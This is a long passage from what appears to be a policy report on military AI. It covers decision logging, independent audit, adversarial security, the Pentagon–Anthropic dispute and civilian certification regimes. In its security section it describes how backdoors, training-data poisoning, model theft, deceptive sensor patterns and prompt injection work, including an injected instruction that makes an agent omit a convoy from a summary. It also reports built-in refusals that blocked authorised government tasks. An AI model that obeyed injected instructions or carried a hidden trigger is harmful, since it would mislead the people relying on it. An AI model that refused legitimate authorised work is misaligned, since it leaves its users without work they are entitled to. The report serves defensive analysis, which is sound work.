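A civilian company can usually keep its logs in a safe building, but a drone that hits its target destroys its own recorder, and a drone that the enemy shoots down may do so too. Transmitting the log during the mission would preserve it, but raw video at 60 MB a second needs a very fast link, and even the track data needs about 16 megabits a second. A much slower link could carry a short summary of each engagement, such as the model version, label, score, time and latest hash. Investigators would then know what the drone reported but could not replay its decision.

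Any transmission can also reveal the sender's position, so units sometimes keep radio silence, and the hashes stay on the device until the silence ends. Someone who gets into the computer before then can rewrite them unnoticed, because no outside copy exists. The device's clock can also drift if it can't receive a time signal, so the device should record when it last set the clock.

An enemy who captures a device learns less from its log if the entries are encrypted and only headquarters holds the key to read them. The crew then can't review last night's false alarm without help, which slows the quick learning that advocates of fast fielding want. Automatic erasure would give stronger protection, but it would also let someone destroy evidence by pretending that capture was close.

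Classification also keeps the log from friendly outsiders. A hash chain partly solves this problem, because officials can black out secret entries but leave their hashes in place. A reader can then confirm the order of the remaining entries and count the missing ones. If officials withhold 400 entries from the two minutes before the shot, for example, the reader at least knows to ask about them.

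### Who may examine the record

An audit is worth little if the people being audited choose the evidence. After a shooting, the unit involved knows most about what happened but has an interest in the result. The contractor understands the model but may prefer to blame the crew. An investigator from another part of the armed forces is more independent but still belongs to the same organisation. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that outsiders tend to see internal audits as less credible, partly because organisations rarely share the results.

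The Port Shuaiba inquiry, in which the US Army investigated a strike on its own post, did not concern AI, but it shows how withholding evidence keeps outsiders from checking an inquiry's conclusions. The Army had not made the nearly 400-page report public when CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* described a heavily redacted copy. The Army's conclusion that it made "every effort" to prevent casualties may be right, but more than 50 pages of the report are completely blank, and the conclusion conflicts with some soldiers' sworn statements, according to The Straits Times. In WSOC-TV's *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses*, Major Stephen Ramsbottom, who was wounded in the attack, asked for an outside investigation.

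An independent auditor of the aid would need security clearance, the full log, a working copy of version 8 and the power to question both the crew and the contractor. An auditor with only the log could establish the order of events but would depend on the contractor for every replay.

### The Minab inquiry

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American strikes hit a school beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base in Minab, southern Iran. Estimates of the death toll vary slightly. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), an NPR interview, cites Drop Site News' count of at least 156 people, including 120 children. According to the interview, a preliminary internal Pentagon investigation determined that the United States was responsible.

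The Pentagon has published no finding about AI's role in the Iran school strike or about what records its systems kept. It does not appear to have released the inquiry's report by early December. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, Bloomberg reported that investigators had found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an over-reliance on AI contributed to the attack. It would be premature to attribute the strike to AI based on a news account of unpublished findings.

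"Over-reliance" could also describe different failures. A system might have proposed the school as a target, or it might have passed on an old image that analysts then failed to check. In the second case, the software could have worked as its makers intended. A log would help distinguish these failures if it recorded the date of each image, the system's output, what the analysts saw and which checks they made. The public doesn't know whether such a log exists.

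Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays a CNN report. The Vincennes case is a reason to want the recorded data too.

Democratic senators demanded the findings in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In October a Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on, although other officials had for months described it as nearly complete. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion. Some elected representatives could then examine the report, but the bill would not by itself make the evidence public, and the Pentagon could still decide when the inquiry was complete.

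### Why a log does not assign responsibility

Even if the investigators of the 4.12 shooting get everything they ask for, the log won't be enough to determine whether the commander was at fault. It shows that "drone, 0.91" appeared 21 seconds before the order and that nobody called air traffic control. The commander may have had time to call and not bothered, or the only telephone may have been broken for a week. She may have been trained to trust any score above 0.90.

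A log of one night also tends to direct attention to the last person who acted. The log doesn't show the engineer who left light aircraft out of the training data or the official who approved the aid without a night test. Investigators need the development records and approval papers to consider their part.

Mahale compared his method, which finds the step that made the difference, with an existing one that finds the step at which the outcome became fixed. On the four-step chain, the two methods identified different steps in 52 of 60 runs. Both answers were defensible, because each method is designed to find a different kind of step. Which step matters more for blame is a legal and moral question that technical analysis can't settle.

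Armed forces can settle part of the question of responsibility in advance. Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV, said the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine makes commanders responsible for their operations whatever automated tool they use. Officials approved the doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. Under this rule a commander can't blame the software for everything, but a court would still need a record of her screen, her training and her other sources of information to judge what she could reasonably have known.

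Past behaviour also helps. If the log shows that crews followed the aid's advice to engage in 398 of the last 400 cases, they may have stopped checking it. They may also have judged every case correctly, if those 398 objects were drones and the two they refused to engage were not. This is another reason to establish afterwards what each object was.

### What a reconstruction trial would have to show

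Armed forces could test how well their logs work before a fatal incident. Testers might stage 60 approaches at a range, using their own cameras and observers to record each one. In half of them, the testers would secretly introduce a problem, such as a clock running three seconds fast, an old model version, a frozen screen or a score altered afterwards. A team that was not present would then try to reconstruct each event from the log alone.

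The team should get the order of events right, identify the planted problems and replay the aid's output to within its normal variation. It should also say when the log lacks the information to answer a question. The 30 untouched approaches prevent a team from scoring well by finding a fault in everything. If the team reconstructed all 30 correctly, the earlier formula would give 95 per cent confidence that it gets fewer than one in ten ordinary engagements wrong, assuming that the staged approaches resemble real ones.

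A second team could work from the 2.4 GB track log and a third from interviews with the crew. If the second team did as well as the team with full video, the base could save a lot of storage. If the second team got the movements right but kept missing the reasons for wrong labels, the video would be worth storing. Testers should repeat some of the events with the recorder destroyed or the radio switched off, since a log that works only on a quiet range would be of little use after an attack.

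## Whether military AI can be secured against an adversary

An enemy who destroys a recorder or jams a radio link attacks only the evidence, but an enemy can also attack the drone-warning aid itself by corrupting its training data, altering its files or misleading its sensors. If an intruder lowers the aid's threshold for advising engagement, the crew could shoot down a helicopter and kill the people aboard, just as they could if an engineer had set the threshold wrongly. A safety analysis that covers only accidents therefore misses some of the ways the aid can contribute to deaths.

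Ordinary tests also tend to overstate how well a system will perform in war, because an enemy who finds a paint scheme that evades the aid can use it every time. Such a scheme may not be hard to find. If each new paint scheme has a 2 per cent chance of making the aid miss a drone, testers who try schemes at random will report that the aid detects the drone about 98 per cent of the time. But an enemy who tries 50 schemes has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.98^50, if the schemes are independent), and one who tries 200 has a 98 per cent chance. The enemy's main obstacle is finding out which schemes worked, since it is hard to learn from outside the base what the aid displayed.

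### Corrupted training data

Data poisoning means putting misleading examples into a model's training data. The most worrying result is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which tests how many bad documents an attacker needs to poison a language model. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by meaningless text, so that a poisoned model would produce gibberish when the phrase appeared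 in its input and behave normally otherwise.

A hundred poisoned documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' text. A bigger training set therefore offered almost no extra protection in this experiment. People had often assumed that it would, because they thought an attacker must control a fixed share of the data.

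The finding applies most directly to military staff tools built on commercial language models, which companies train on huge amounts of public text. But gibberish is easy to plant and to notice, and the researchers left open whether so few documents could plant something subtler during this stage of training. They also left open whether the pattern holds for much larger models, and did not test image networks like the aid's. The aid's 9,000 recordings are few enough for the contractor to guard against planted data by making and labelling them itself, which nobody can do for the public web.

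Besides keeping provenance records, developers can screen data for odd examples and fingerprint their files, though a file may already be bad when it is fingerprinted. Testing the finished model is a poor substitute. If a backdoor's trigger could be any three-word sequence from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion candidates, and testers trying a million a day would need more than 2,700 years to get through them all.

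### Compromised suppliers, tampered updates and stolen models

An adversary may find it easier to break into a supplier than into a military base. Buyers can write security requirements into contracts and inspect what arrives, but they often know little about their suppliers' own suppliers.

Digital signatures protect updates on the way to the base. The contractor signs each update with a secret key, and the aid refuses any file without a valid signature. This protection fails if an attacker steals the key or changes the software before the contractor signs it. In 2020 attackers added malicious code to an update from SolarWinds, a maker of network software, before the company signed it, and up to 18,000 customers installed the update. Hash chains have a similar limit when they protect logs, since they also preserve false entries from an intruder who already controls the computer.

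A thief who copies the aid's model can test attacks on it. Trying 200 paint schemes on the copy might take an afternoon, with no drones lost and no warning to the base. Encryption protects the file in storage, but the computer has to decrypt the model to run it, so an enemy who captures a device near the front may be able to extract the model. Special hardware can make extraction slower and more expensive. Forces could also put different models on different devices, so that one capture reveals less, but they would then have to test every model.

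### Misleading sensor inputs

An enemy can mislead a military AI system without access to its software, by using paint, decoys, heat sources or false radio signals to deceive its sensors. Researchers have shown that carefully designed patterns can make an image-recognition network mislabel an object that a person would recognise.

Many of these demonstrations used research models. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, instead tested published attacks on the sign-recognition systems of commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function, but they transferred poorly to other systems, and overall success was much lower than earlier research had suggested. One likely reason is that commercial systems commonly remember a sign once they have detected it, so an attacker who wants to hide a sign has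 to prevent the system from detecting it even once.

The aid tracks objects over time, so it might get similar protection. If a pattern hid a drone in 90 per cent of the camera's looks, and the aid kept any detection, the drone would have only about a 12 per cent chance of staying hidden through 20 independent looks. But keeping detections would help an enemy who wanted the aid to report a drone that wasn't there, because one false detection would persist.

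Laboratory success against a single network is therefore weak evidence that an attack would defeat a complete military system. The low overall success on cars is not very reassuring either, because those attacks targeted cameras looking at road signs and the researchers mostly reused methods designed for other models. A state with a stolen copy of the aid could design an attack for that exact model and test it against thermal images and radar too.

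The usual defence is to compare several sensors, since a pattern that fools a camera may not fool a radar. But the aid needs a rule for what to do when they disagree. The Ministry of Defence requires teams to consider whether a system under attack should "fail safe", for instance by stopping, or "fail operational", by continuing to work in some form. If the aid gives no advice whenever its sensors disagree, helicopters are safer, but the enemy can stop the advice before a raid by making the sensors disagree.

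### Hostile instructions in text

Suppose an AI agent is summarising captured documents, and one contains an instruction to leave a certain convoy out of the summary. The agent may follow it, because the model receives its orders and the document as a single stream of text and cannot reliably distinguish between them. This attack is called prompt injection.

Developers can train models to ignore such instructions or filter them out, but these defences often work less well than tests suggest. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. In most of the original tests, almost no attacks succeeded. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time.

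Restricting what the agent can do is safer. An agent that reads enemy documents should not be able to issue orders or change the aid's settings. This limits the damage but doesn't prevent it, because an officer may still act on a summary that omits a convoy.

### What the security rules require

The Ministry of Defence requires teams to analyse reasonable threats in the setting where they plan to use the AI, including threats to the development environment, suppliers and data. They must put safeguards in place against every threat they identify. They should also leave attackers as few openings as is reasonably practicable, and must tell the risk owner about every known vulnerability that remains.

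Under paragraphs 195 to 197, security work covers both conventional risks, such as data breaches, and interference with the AI itself through poisoned data or misleading inputs. The ministry accepts that its traditional methods may not be enough because AI changes so fast, and suggests that a system may need to be "self-defending and self-monitoring". That is hard to reconcile with the ministry's rule on testing old and new behaviour after an update, because a system that adjusted its own thresholds to resist an attack would then behave in ways nobody had tested.

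The word "reasonable" also leaves a gap. It keeps the analysis short enough to manage, but an enemy has a strong incentive to look for the threats the team dismissed.

American requirements come from several sources. One is the Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025), which adapts the department's existing cyber risk management process to AI so that programs do not have to satisfy a completely separate regime.

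Congress added legal duties in the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, which became law in December 2025. Section 1512 gave the defense secretary 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to develop a department-wide policy on AI security. The policy must address threats including model tampering, data leakage, prompt injection, model extraction and supply chain attacks. Section 1513 calls for a security framework for companies that provide AI to the department, covering risks such as poisoned data, tampering and theft. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board can't waive these statutory duties, though it could probably waive some of the rules that officials write to fulfil them.

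Allied guidance offers more practical help with data. *AI Data Security* (May 2025), by the US National Security Agency and other American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies, recommends tracking where data came from, checking it for changes, encrypting it and signing approved revisions. The agencies treat drift as a data security risk alongside poisoning. This is sensible because engineers watching the aid's error rate might not be able to tell a slow poisoning campaign from a natural change in the local birds.

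### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

A model can be secure against outsiders and still leave its user dependent on the company that made it. The Pentagon and Anthropic have spent most of 2026 in court over that dependence.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 27 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon later gave its organisations 180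 days to remove Anthropic's products.

Under Secretary Emil Michael argued in a four-page memorandum making the Pentagon's case that the department would be using a "black box controlled by a hostile party", and that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also objected to terms that would constrain the department beyond what the law requires. In a later declaration, he said that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its two restrictions. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) makes a related argument about "operational uncertainty" when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses.

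Anthropic argued that it knew the limits of its own product. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. In court, the company argued that the government was punishing it for its public criticism.

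On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and held that the government had retaliated unlawfully against the company's speech. She found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude, or alter or shut down a deployed model. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its two contractual restrictions. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other black-box model. Lin noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, after the formal designation, to say that they were "very close" to a deal.

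On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law, 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block tasks that officials considered authorised, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority relied partly on Anthropic's own statement that it builds restrictions into Claude. It saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but held that the law does not require a bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covers a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly.

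The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but it does not ban Claude from the rest of the government. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, when the request still appeared to be pending, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expected the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

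Neither side's position settles how much an armed force should depend on one supplier. Lin's findings are strong evidence that Anthropic could not have switched Claude off remotely on the Pentagon's systems. They would not apply to a model that runs on the vendor's own servers and that a unit uses over the internet, because the vendor could cut off access at any time.

Built-in refusals are a more realistic concern, because they are already in the model when it is delivered. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. A commander who needs an answer within seconds cannot wait for the vendor to do that. But testers can look for refusals by giving the model realistic tasks, and the Pentagon already evaluates each new Claude model before approving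 it for operational use. Openly stated restrictions are also easier to plan around than secret sabotage.

If a supplier stops delivering new versions, the deployed model will keep working because it does not change by itself, but it will become less useful as the enemy's equipment and methods change. Switching to another closed model leaves the buyer about as dependent on a supplier as before. Having a second supplier whose model has already passed the tests would offer better protection, but it would require testing everything twice.

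The dispute also concerns reliability. Amodei still considers today's most advanced AI too unreliable for autonomous weapons, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. A maker may know about failures that the buyer has not found. The Pentagon could test Amodei's claim instead of relying on his word. The litigation won't test it, because neither ruling depended on how often Claude makes mistakes.

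### Rapid patching and retesting

Until the new tests finish, the base has to run either an unpatched aid with a known security hole or a patched one with unknown error rates. Waiting becomes more dangerous once the fix is public, because attackers can study it to find the hole. If the base then faces a 1 per cent chance of a break-in each day and retesting takes 20 days, the chance of at least one break-in before the tests finish is about 18 per cent.

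For many fixes, engineers could shorten the wait by running the 2,995 recorded test approaches through the patched aid overnight and comparing every score with the old one. If all the scores match exactly, the fix has not changed the aid's answers on those recordings, and most of the earlier evidence still applies. The engineers would also have to check that the aid keeps up with live sensors, because a slower computer might drop camera frames. In the meantime, the base could disconnect the aid from outside networks, though the aid would then lose automatic updates to the flight schedule.

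A weakness inside the model takes longer to fix than a software bug, because there is no single line of code to correct. Developers usually train a replacement, but training a network to resist deceptive images can make it less accurate on ordinary ones. The replacement therefore needs the full tests, even if the enemy is already exploiting the weakness.

Retraining on recordings from combat also lets the enemy influence the training data. An enemy who expected the contractor to retrain every week could fly drones that behave like gulls, hoping that hurried staff would label the recordings "bird". Advocates of fast fielding are right that a known weakness should not go unfixed for six months, but the contractor still needs time to check the new labels.

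### Secrecy and outside audit

Cryptographers try to design ciphers that remain secure even if the enemy knows everything except the key, which users can change in minutes. An AI aid for detecting drones has no equivalent of a key. If an auditor reports publicly that it misses drones approaching from the direction of a low sun, the enemy can exploit that weakness until the contractor has trained, tested and delivered a new version. Armed forces therefore have a good reason to keep detailed test results secret.

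Secrecy can also protect weak claims. In the Anthropic case, the government's first explanation relied on the claim that the company had backdoor access to deployed models. Government lawyers backed away from that claim after Anthropic challenged it in court, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The claim might have gone unanswered if nobody outside the Pentagon had examined the memorandum.

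The Ministry of Defence wants as much transparency as its security constraints allow. Security-cleared examiners who work for neither the contractor nor the base could see every test result for the aid. The public could learn who the examiners were, how many attacks they tried and whether the aid passed, but not which attacks worked. The ministry could also publish a digital fingerprint of the secret report, so that nobody could change the report unnoticed. Outsiders would still have to trust the ministry's choice of examiners.

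### Whether continuous monitoring is enough

The Department of War (2025) announced a new approach to cyber risk in September 2025, meant to keep systems continuously monitored and actively defended. Monitoring is supposed to catch threats that were unknown when a system was approved for fielding. It works well against many conventional break-ins, because intruders often spend days or weeks inside a network before they do serious damage, and an alert gives defenders time to remove them.

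Monitoring is much less useful when the first sign of an attack is the harm itself. An aid with a backdoor could correctly label 3,000 crewed aircraft at 50 bases, then fail when the enemy shows it the trigger, leaving the crew half a minute to notice the problem. By the earlier formula, those 3,000 successes would support an error rate below one in 1,000, but they are no evidence about the backdoor because none of them included the trigger.

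Monitoring can reasonably replace some of the proof before fielding if people are likely to notice an attack in time, can undo the harm and have a fallback that the same attack would not disable. A tool that orders spare parts usually meets these conditions. Staff will notice 400 unwanted tyres, send them back and order by telephone until somebody fixes the tool. A gun that fires on the aid's label without waiting for the crew meets none of them, and neither does an agent that reads enemy documents and can order a strike. Those uses should wait until independent attackers, who have studied the system and its defences, have repeatedly tried and failed to cause a lethal error.

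While it waits, the base could use a version of the aid that sounds an alarm for every approaching object and leaves the crew to identify it. An enemy who fooled that version might get a drone past the base, but could not use the aid to convince the crew that a helicopter was a drone.

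## How civilian safety-critical sectors compare

Civilian industries decided how much safety evidence a dangerous machine needs, and who should judge that evidence, long before military AI existed. Software faults in airliners, cars and radiotherapy machines can kill people, and regulators in all three fields now also have to deal with components built with machine learning.

| Sector | Required failure rate or rigour | Rules for learned components | Approval of updates | Recording duty | Independent approver | Accident investigation |
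| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aviation (large airliners) | Under one in a billion flight hours for each catastrophic failure; five levels of rigour for software | Draft standard that excludes the two most critical levels | The regulator, or an organisation it has authorised, approves design changes | Crash-proof flight data and voice recorders | Civil aviation regulator | Independent state body, which publishes its report |
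| Road vehicles | Four levels of rigour; numerical targets only for hardware faults | Voluntary specification | Under UN rules, makers report updates that affect an approved feature | Under UN rules, automated vehicles record who or what was driving | State authority under UN rules; US makers certify their own vehicles | Police, regulators and, in some countries, an independent body |
| Medical devices | Three software classes; no common failure rate | Regulators' guidance | New review of significant changes, unless an approved plan covers them | Design and complaint files; no common event recorder | Regulator in the US; certification body in the EU | Mainly the maker, which reports serious harm to the regulator |
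| Military AI (Britain and the US) | Each project sets its own targets | JSP 936 in Britain; test guidance in the US | New tests, with approval inside the ministry | No common rule on logging each decision | Usually part of the same ministry | Usually the armed forces, which may withhold the report |

### Aviation's one in a billion

Makers of large airliners must show that each type of catastrophic failure, such as the loss of all flight controls, occurs less than once per billion flight hours. Regulators derived this limit from the accident rate at the time, which was about one serious accident per million flight hours. Technical systems caused roughly a tenth of those accidents, or about one per ten million flight hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided that rate equally among them.

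For hardware, engineers can support such a number by calculation. If two independent computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This calculation doesn't work for software, because two copies of a program share every bug. Testing can't establish a rate that low either, as explained earlier.

Aviation's substitute is DO-178C, a standard that the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, issued in 2011. It has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives, compared with 26 for level D. At level A, engineers link every requirement to code and tests, and people other than the authors check much of the work. The tests must also show that each condition in each decision can change the outcome on its own. Meeting level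 A does not establish a failure rate. The best argument for the standard is the safety record of airliners whose software met it or its predecessors.

DO-178C is poorly suited to neural networks. The program that runs a network has few decision points, so a handful of tests can cover them all without showing how the network labels a helicopter. EUROCAE and SAE International, an American engineering society, have therefore been working since 2019 on a joint standard for learned components, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

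SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US regulator, describes a draft that covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before release. Engineers can't use the draft above level C, the level for failures that strain the crew or injure people but would not normally kill anyone. Its first issue excludes cybersecurity and human factors. The draft treats safety largely as performance against agreed error thresholds, which somebody still has to choose.

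The first SAE ballot on the standard drew about 1,800 comments. At the time, the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December. A report on how the standard might extend to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, is due in mid-2027.

European regulators are at a similar stage. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI, partly to bring the requirements of the EU's AI Act into aviation. Comments closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that by September the agency had not published its responses and a second proposal was still to come. In a separate concept paper, EASA (2026) extended its technical guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations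 in which the human user may be absent, and accepted comments until 12 August. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US transport department's repository, also describes uncertainty over how to certify such systems with confidence.

Civil aviation therefore offers armed forces no finished rulebook for learned components. Its more mature lesson may be the way it handles crashes.

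### Recorders and independent investigators

Airliners carry one recorder for flight data and one for cockpit sound, in cases that can survive an hour in a fire at 1,100 °C. After a crash, an independent state body extracts and analyses the recordings. Its investigation follows international rules in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention on civil aviation. The sole objective is to prevent accidents, and the investigation does not apportion blame, so witnesses have less reason to stay silent. The investigators should issue a preliminary report within 30 days and publish the final one, if possible within a year.

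These safeguards can still fail. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a flight-control function that relied on a single sensor had repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had rated a malfunction of this function as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. The US regulator had delegated much of the checking to Boeing staff. Data from the first aircraft's recorder showed the faulty sensor readings within weeks, but the 737 MAX kept flying until after the second crash.

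The drone-warning aid's risk rating depends on a similar assumption about its commander. Independent approval adds little protection if the approver accepts that assumption without a trial.

### Road vehicles

Carmakers use ISO 26262, a standard for faults in electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how easily the driver could avoid that harm. Together these ratings give a level from A to D. At level D, the strictest, random hardware faults should cause the hazard less than once in 100 million hours. As in aviation, the standard prescribes methods for software but sets no failure rate.

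The rating for the driver has bands that engineers can test. A hazard is difficult to control if fewer than 90 per cent of drivers could avoid the harm, and simple to control if at least 99 per cent could. Armed forces could adopt these bands immediately. By the earlier formula, to claim that more than 90 per cent of commanders would overrule a wrong label, a team would need 29 out of 29 commanders to do so in trials. To claim 99 per cent, it would need 299 out of 299.

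A camera network can also misclassify the white side of a lorry as sky when every part is working as designed. Another standard, ISO 21448, deals with such hazards. Al-Refai and colleagues note that it emphasises defining the operational design domain (ODD), detecting when the system has left it, and then falling back to safe behaviour. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to AI. It covers safety requirements for learned components, the life cycle of their data and the argument that the components are safe enough, but it doesn't set a common error limit. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which standards bodies use before they have the agreement needed for a full standard.

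UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane while the driver does something else. Each car must record the times at which the system switched on or off, prompted the driver to take over, began an emergency manoeuvre or had a serious failure. Investigators can then tell whether the car or the driver was in control. The recorder doesn't have to keep camera images, so it could not support a replay. A recorder of this type at the base would show that the aid recommended engagement and the commander followed the recommendation, but not why the aid classified a light aircraft as a drone.

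In January 2026, UN negotiators finished draft rules for automated driving in general and scheduled a final vote for June. Under the draft, a manufacturer would present a safety case, undergo an audit of its safety management, pass track and road tests, and monitor and report on its vehicles after sale. The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. This is similar to the British ministry's "Globally At Least Equivalent" standard but stricter, because many human drivers are neither competent nor careful.

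Monitoring after sale works well for cars partly because so many of them drive on similar roads. The National Academies committee describes fleets that save data mainly when the AI and the driver disagree, so people have less to label. The base could likewise save data whenever the commander overrules the aid. This would miss cases where she wrongly agreed with it, so the base would still need the random samples recommended earlier.

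### Medical devices and advance approval of changes

IEC 62304 sorts medical software into three classes by whether a failure could cause no injury, minor injury, or serious injury or death. It sets no failure rate, but it requires developers to document the detailed design of every software unit in the highest class. A trained network has no such design, so the standard fits it as badly as DO-178C does.

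American regulators have found a practical way to handle retraining. A maker normally has to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review a significant change to a device. Since a law of December 2022, it can submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can later make the changes in it without another review. The plan has three parts, which for the drone-warning aid might read as follows:

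- Planned changes: the contractor may retrain the model on new paint schemes for the six known types of drone. It may not add a sensor, add a label or change the threshold for advising engagement.
- Protocol: the contractor must collect new recordings, have two people label each one, and test every version on 2,995 approaches by crewed aircraft that it has never used before. A single mistake rules the version out.
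- Impact assessment: the main danger is that the new version mislabels helicopters. The base keeps the previous version ready and returns to it if that happens.

If the enemy repaints its drones, a new version of the system that passes the tests set in advance can go into service the same night. Advocates of proof can therefore set the tests before there is time pressure without denying advocates of fast fielding the speed they want. Of the civilian practices in the table, this one does the most to narrow the dispute between the two groups.

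The method has limits in war. If an enemy switched to a new type of drone, the plan would not cover it, and the contractor would need a new approval when time was shortest. Frequent updates also give bad versions more chances to pass. If all 12 monthly versions narrowly failed to meet the limit, there would be a 46 per cent chance that at least one passed by luck. Reusing the same recordings would save money but increase this risk, because the contractor could tune the model to them.

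The medical sector is a weaker guide to recording and investigation. American device makers must report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, which publishes many of the reports, but the makers usually do most of the investigating. Medical devices have no common equivalent of the flight recorder.

### The EU's logging duty

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, monitor the system after sale and follow its operation. Solozobov writes that providers and users must keep the logs for at least six months and that the law does not specify a data format.

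The EU AI Act's most specific logging requirements are for remote biometric identification, such as searching a crowd for a wanted face. The logs must record when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who checked the match. For other high-risk systems, a provider could dispute whether it has to keep the input.

The duty was to apply from August 2026. In July the EU postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that screen job applicants, and to a later date for AI built into regulated products. Mahale reports that legislators blamed the late arrival of standards and national authorities. He also points out that people affected by certain AI decisions have had a right to an explanation since 2 August 2026, but the logs that could support one will not be compulsory until 16 months later.

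One of the delayed standards is prEN 18229-1, a draft on logging, transparency and human oversight that the joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is preparing. Once the EU formally recognises such a standard, providers that follow it are presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers. Defence ministries might find prEN 18229-1 useful as a minimum requirement, since suppliers that also sell to civilian buyers will probably build their logging to match it.

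The EU AI Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sold a high-risk system to both airports and air bases, the airport version would still have to comply. Air base buyers could use their contract to ask for the same log that the Act requires.

### Where the aid would stop in civil aviation

Suppose a civil aviation regulator had to approve the drone-warning aid, with its advice to engage, under the rules for airliners.

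The assessment would begin with what could go wrong. Advising the crew to fire on a crewed aircraft could kill everyone aboard, so the regulator would class the failure as catastrophic unless the commander could reliably catch it. At night she has half a minute and no other source of information, so the regulator would be unlikely to rely much on her to catch it.

The ministry's limit was one mistake in 1,000 crewed aircraft. At ten crewed aircraft a month, that is about one mistake every 73,000 hours, while the civil target is one every billion hours. Even if the commander caught 99 of every 100 mistakes, the rate of uncaught mistakes would be about 140 times the civil target. To meet the target without her help, the aid would have to make less than one mistake in 13.7 million crewed aircraft. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 41 million trials without a mistake,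 which would take more than 300,000 years at a base with ten crewed aircraft a month.

Conventional software can pass this step because DO-178C accepts rigorous development in place of a measured failure rate. The aid's application would end here, because software whose failure could be catastrophic must meet level A, and even the draft standard for learned components only goes up to level C.

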